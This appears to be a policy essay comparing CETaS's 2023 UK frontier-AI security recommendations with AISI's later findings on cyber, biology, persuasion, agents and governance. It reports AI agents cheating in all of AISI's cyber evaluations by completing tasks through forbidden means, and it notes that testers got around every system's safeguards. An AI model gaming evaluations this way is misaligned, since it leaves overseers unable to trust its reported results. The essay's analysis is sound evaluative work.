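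The paper's main addition was to consider whether malicious actors were ready to adopt the technology. A new ability does no harm until somebody wants it, trusts it and knows how to use it. Participants in the 2023 terrorism workshop had already suggested that jihadists, who care about the authenticity of their message, would be reluctant to leave it to a chatbot, while the extreme right might care less who or what delivers it. The same improvement in chatbots could therefore be an inflection point for one movement and make little difference to another.

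Few AI evaluations measure anything of this kind. According to CREST, 85.6% of evaluations concern what a model can do, 5.3% how people interact with it and 9.1% its wider effects. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) likewise argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* that a cybersecurity risk assessment has to include how attackers adopt AI and how much damage they could do with it.

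Adoption is hard to observe. Intelligence agencies hold much of the evidence, which appears only after somebody has started using the tool, whereas a laboratory can test a model's abilities before release. Readiness to adopt AI may also change quickly once a tool becomes easy to use. Knowing that criminals are slow to adopt AI today helps decide where to put investigators this year, but it is a poor reason to ignore a sharp rise in what the models can do.

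### What AISI has measured since

Such a rise has happened in hacking. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later the figure was 50%, and one model had completed some tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. Models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks, so the government's forecast about full automation was right for the period it covered.

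It was soon out of date. AISI tracks the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete with a given rate of success. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* cut the estimated doubling time for this length from 8 months to 4.7, which means it grows almost sixfold in a year rather than almost threefold. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, then exceeded even the faster trend. It completed all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, so these tests could no longer measure its limit. A newer version also completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks, in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other. These networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

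AISI then built harder ranges. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest range in every completed run without human help. The range had stronger security controls, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

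Even allowing for those advantages, the result goes beyond CETaS's description of AI as an assistant to unskilled hackers, because the models planned and carried out the whole attack. The NCSC, Martin's old organisation, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). CETaS's question about wholly new types of attack is still open, because finding an unplanned route through a network is not inventing a new kind of attack.

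Less careful users may soon have similar abilities. In 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

CETaS's reassurance about weapons is also less convincing now. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than specialists with doctorates on AISI's hard, open-ended biology and chemistry questions. The specialists scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. People without scientific training who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure compared with a group that used only the internet. AISI also found that novices could succeed at difficult practical laboratory tasks with a model's help. This undercuts CETaS's claim that beginners would not know what to ask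 or how to use the answers. But beginners would still need materials and equipment, and AISI tested general laboratory skills, not the making of a weapon.

Developers' safeguards make misuse harder, but to varying degrees. AISI found a way around them in every system it tested. Experts needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one system, and more than seven hours to get them from another released six months later.

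The judgement on disinformation has held up better. AISI found that larger models are more persuasive, that developers can train models to be more persuasive still, and that the most persuasive techniques tend to make a model less accurate. About 13% of eligible UK voters used a chatbot to research the 2024 election in the week before it. But in an experiment on political questions, people who used a chatbot and people who searched the internet became better informed by almost exactly the same amount. This result supports the interviewees who doubted that better content alone would transform politics, though it concerns people looking for information, not the targets of a deliberate campaign.

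On radicalisation, AISI's figures are relevant only to CETaS's assumption that machines lack the human touch. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Many people evidently find chatbots good enough company, but the survey did not test whether extremists can exploit this.

Agents have become far more capable than those CETaS examined. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. That success rate is still too low for unsupervised work on critical infrastructure, and greater skill has made agents unreliable in another way. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. CETaS had worried mostly about agents that misunderstood a task.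 An agent that completes the task by forbidden means is harder to catch because the finished work may look correct.

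## What CETaS asked of the AI Safety Institute and what followed

AISI was six weeks old when CETaS published its December 2023 report. Janjeva and colleagues called the institute a positive step and thought the coming months would settle its role and scope. They regarded China's agreement to the Bletchley Declaration as a feat, even if a symbolic one.

CETaS had more doubts about the plan for governments to test models before release. It took the plan to mean that leading developers would release nothing without a government test, which was more than the companies had promised. It asked which companies counted as leading, which governments would help AISI, what testing methods they would agree on, and whether AISI had the expertise. It was also unclear whether developers would have to resubmit a model after an update like the one that gave ChatGPT voice and image abilities that autumn.

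### Testing more than the model

CETaS's main request was for AISI to give priority to socio-technical evaluation, which covers how people and institutions use a model as well as what the model can do. It adapted a framework that Laura Weidinger and colleagues had published that October. The framework has three layers:

- **Capability:** what the system can produce or do.
- **Human interaction:** what happens between the system and the people who use it or encounter its output.
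- **Systemic and structural:** conditions in society that make the harm more or less likely.

CETaS applied the layers to political disinformation and listed 16 evaluation tasks. At the capability layer, testers might ask a model for many versions of one false story. At the interaction layer, they might run a survey experiment to see whether the stories change readers' opinions. At the systemic layer, they might measure how much synthetic material is circulating on a platform, how much people trust traditional media and how close the election is.

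Janjeva and colleagues divided the risk into four parts: whether a system can create the content, whether people will believe it, whether a campaign can produce it at scale, and how far it will spread. Tests of the model alone can settle only the first. Scale, for example, depends partly on how much human help the model needs. If a skilled operator has to correct every draft, a campaign can't grow much faster than its staff. Earlier research had found that GPT-3 produced better disinformation when a person worked back and forth with it.

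This is a good argument against treating a capability score as a measure of risk. A mediocre model that anyone can download just before a close vote may do more damage than one that writes excellent propaganda nobody distributes. But CETaS only planned such an evaluation and left the tests to later researchers.

### An agent that compiles dossiers

CETaS tested an intelligence tool called llm_osint, though not with the three-layer framework. This free program uses a language model to gather open-source intelligence on a named person. An agent first searches the web for basic facts such as age, education and employment. It then writes more detailed questions based on those facts and looks up the answers, such as a politician's voting history or reviews of an actor's recent work. Once the dossier is complete, the user can ask for a CV, a psychological profile or a phishing email.

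The researchers asked for a phishing email to Alan Turing. The program produced a courteous letter from an invented Cambridge professor who was stuck on a codebreaking problem and wanted to see the methods Turing used against the Enigma machine. The letter named Charles Babbage as a referee, although Babbage had died in 1871.

The agent recovered from some failures. When a search for somebody's pets returned the person's age, it recognised the mistake and searched again. But when it found two follower counts for an actor's Instagram account, 2.6 million and 8.4 million, it reported them as a range. A human analyst would have checked how old the figures were, and the lower one was several years old. CETaS called the system "simple and effective" and noted that using it took no coding skill. CETaS gave no error rate or comparison with a human analyst, so the trial shows what such a tool can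 do but not how reliably it does it.

The three layers would have raised further questions. A capability test could have counted the stale facts in a hundred dossiers. An interaction test could have measured how many of those errors analysts caught under time pressure. A systemic evaluation would have considered who else could get the program, which was available to anyone with an internet connection.

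In a second case study, CETaS built a simulated village whose residents were language-model agents. They kept plausible daily schedules, but one did not recognise that it could not work in the library and eat lunch in the café at the same time. Small ambiguities also grew as the system built on its own summaries. After two agents chatted about breakfast, one's record implied that they had agreed what to eat, while the other's implied that they had already eaten it. A short test of either agent might have missed this problem. CETaS concluded that such systems were better suited to assisting people than to directing them.

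### The cost of wider testing

Socio-technical tests are harder to standardise than capability tests. Two laboratories can ask a model the same chemistry questions and compare the scores, but the result of a persuasion experiment depends on the country, the issue and the participants. One government interviewee told CETaS that AI lacked even the basic theory of measurement that would let a law demand, for example, a score of 5 for explainability. Engineers have such a theory for bridges. CETaS acknowledged in a footnote that any evaluation covers only some risks, and that choosing them involves a value judgement.

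Wider testing could also strain a small institute. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want AISI to take on new work in several areas but warn it not to overstretch its technical staff, whom they call "its most critical asset".

The work is still worth doing, but these are reasons to divide it. A university can survey trust in the media without access to an unreleased model. AISI's rarest advantage is early access, so it makes sense for AISI to run the interaction tests that need it, such as measuring how persuasive a new model is before its public release.

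### Requests to other bodies

Many of the December recommendations were for other organisations:

- **Intelligence agencies** should put warnings about accuracy into their AI tools and consider how the tools affect warrants. When a warrant expires, an agency must delete what it collected, which is much harder to do with a model trained on the material than with a database. CETaS therefore recommended research into "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples.
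- **Security bodies that commission AI agents** should keep a person involved, record every action and document the worst the system could do.
- **The NCSC and the Cabinet Office** should match their guidance to users' skills. Experienced programmers could experiment with AI-written code, while others needed training in its limits.
- **The Electoral Commission and Ofcom**, the communications regulator, should decide which uses of generative AI political parties must declare.
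- **The Home Office** should clarify the law on models trained on images of child sexual abuse, and with counter-terrorism police commission better evidence on how terrorists use AI.

### The record to late 2026

| What CETaS wanted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Priority for socio-technical evaluation | Partly met |
| A central register of model and system cards | Unclear |
| Testing before release that is open enough to earn public trust | Partly met |
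| Wider use of existing law before new AI law | Unclear |
| More computing power, data and staff | Partly met |
| Shared international evaluation tools | Met |
| Clear international targets | Unmet |
| No race to the bottom | Unmet |

AISI has done some socio-technical evaluation, particularly of human interaction. It published its experiments on how chatbots persuade people in the journal *Science*. In June 2026 it released a benchmark, covering five languages in text and speech, based on how real users try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. CETaS had included a similar test among its 16 tasks, but AISI may not have been following its advice, because the government had already promised such research when it launched the institute. AISI's surveys of chatbot use are also relevant to the systemic layer, but its best-known results are still about what models can do.

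CETaS wanted a single register of model cards, which describe a model's training, abilities and limits, and system cards, which cover the product built around it. The register would help officials in any department judge whether a system suited their purpose and how much risk to accept. AISI shared its test results within government, which may have met part of this need. But a department choosing software also needs to know which uses the developer advises against, and it is unclear whether officials have a common register for that.

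**Openness and access.** By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models. Until then it had shared its results mainly with officials and AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trends report was its first public analysis of those results, and techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that it presents them in aggregate. Readers could see the direction of progress but had less information for judging a particular product. AISI has since published detailed tests of named models, including tests on its hardest cyber range.

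Parliament has also had trouble getting answers. In a letter to AISI's director, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had not confirmed a request for a meeting in July until September. AISI then offered a date in the conference recess, when MPs were unavailable.

CETaS's question about which companies would take part soon proved relevant. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs reported in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models before release, and wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused.

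A more serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration withdrew its request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026), and AISI regained access after 17 days.

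CETaS had asked which governments would help AISI, but not what would happen if a developer's own government objected. UK legislation would only partly solve that problem. Parliament could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but an American company facing conflicting instructions from the British and US governments might delay its British release.

Janjeva and colleagues wanted the government to extend existing law before writing new laws for AI. They feared that a law on AI could take so long to pass that it would address faults developers had already fixed. The government first raised the idea of the Online Safety Bill in 2019, but the House of Lords did not approve it until September 2023. Some interviewees thought that contract and copyright law could already deal with many problems. This position was more cautious than that of the August briefing paper,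 which had shown interest in licensing, though CETaS limited it to the "immediate term".

The government later began drafting a bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that it would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and move AISI to arm's length from ministers. In April 2026 a minister repeated the policy of regulating the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In November the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) noted.

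The UK has held back from new frontier AI law, as CETaS advised for the short term. It is less clear how far ministers have extended existing law instead. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to obtain models, require incident reports or stop a deployment. CETaS's argument about speed has also weakened with time. Waiting a few months to avoid a badly aimed law is reasonable, but after three years the government could have passed a law giving AISI access to models, which would not have needed to specify any particular technical fault.

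**Computing power, data and staff.** One academic told CETaS in 2023 that the government should stop talking about an "AI superpower" until it paid its technologists properly and gave them adequate computers and data. Recruitment has gone better than this comment suggested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing leading technical talent into government on lower salaries than private companies pay, though MPs still thought in 2026 that AISI's access to talent needed protection. The government announced the Isambard-AI supercomputer in September 2023, before CETaS made its request. There is less evidence about data.

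Shared tools are the clearest international success. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free software for building and running evaluations. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. In May 2026 AISI agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on best practice in evaluation. The international scientific report that countries backed at Bletchley reached its second edition in February 2026, with more than 100 expert authors and the support of more than 30 countries and organisations, according to techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026).

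CETaS had also wanted clear targets. Two institutes can run the same test in Inspect and still disagree about which score makes a model too dangerous to release. The UK hasn't settled this for itself, and the first of the ten gaps the MPs identified is the lack of defined thresholds for acceptable risk. CETaS wanted an international network of independent auditors too. Britain has a growing industry of firms that test and audit AI, but the MPs found that nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.

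Janjeva and colleagues worried that governments would rush AI into high-risk uses for fear of falling behind their adversaries. One interviewee estimated that Chinese language models were about a year behind American and British ones in 2023, while another warned that talk of rivalry could become self-fulfilling. Janjeva and colleagues thought exchanges between engineers and academics on standards bodies might last longer than political contacts.

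CETaS wanted enough diplomacy to stop the adoption of AI from getting ahead of research on its safety. That has not happened, judging by the MPs' conclusion that frontier AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks. The MPs did not show that fear of adversaries was the cause, and commercial competition could have the same effect. The UK will have another opportunity when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that it could lead an effort to agree global guardrails against loss of control, but only if the US and China join.

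### From safety to security

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In proceedings published by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. The minister said AISI would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. The department dealt with bias elsewhere, the minister added, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

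The word "always" is hard to reconcile with the institute's founding document, in which the government listed bias and damage to trust in institutions among the effects AISI would evaluate. The minister described a narrower remit. In practice AISI has kept some of its social research, including work on persuasion, so the change was smaller than the new name might suggest.

The new remit closely matches the malicious risks in CETaS's December report, but it fits the report's broad notion of security much less well. That notion also includes unintended harm, such as faulty AI in public services causing people to lose their benefits and their trust in the state. A biased welfare tool now looks like a matter for the fairness programme.

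There is a practical case for this division, because a small institute can't test everything and few other bodies can test a model's knowledge of nerve agents. The drawback is that each team may see only part of the problem. If a gang exploits a faulty welfare tool, the fairness team may find the fault and the security team may find the gang, but CETaS wanted evaluators to study how one problem makes the other worse.

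### The 2026 report on the next wave

CETaS returned to frontier AI in April 2026 with a report on what might follow the current generation of models. According to Horton, it identified 15 emerging approaches, including new model designs, training methods and hardware. CETaS expected progress to come from combining several of them, rather than from a single breakthrough or larger models alone. It still expected access to large amounts of computing power to separate leading countries from the rest. A promising alternative may look weak at first because developers have put so much effort into improving today's methods. Automating AI research could let them pursue many more alternatives at once.

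CETaS recommended that the government set up a permanent, cross-disciplinary team to assess AI for national security. It also wanted secure sandboxes (isolated environments for testing advanced systems), shared access to experimental hardware, a broader base of skills, and safer ways to exchange information with AI companies.

AISI's testers can examine only systems that already exist, whereas the proposed assessment team could consider how a new kind of chip or training method might change the balance between countries. Their work would overlap somewhat, since AISI's founding mission was to minimise surprise. A separate team would be most useful if it gave AISI early warning of what to test and didn't compete with it for the same few specialists.

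CETaS also called for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to its use in the public sector. In 2023 it had warned that the fear of missing out was leading organisations to adopt AI badly. Ardi Janjeva, the lead author of the December 2023 report, later told Horton that a country that waits for the effects of AI to appear will lose its "strategic advantage". The two positions are compatible if departments test systems properly before using them. Sandboxes would help, because officials could find a tool's faults before connecting it to a service people depend on.
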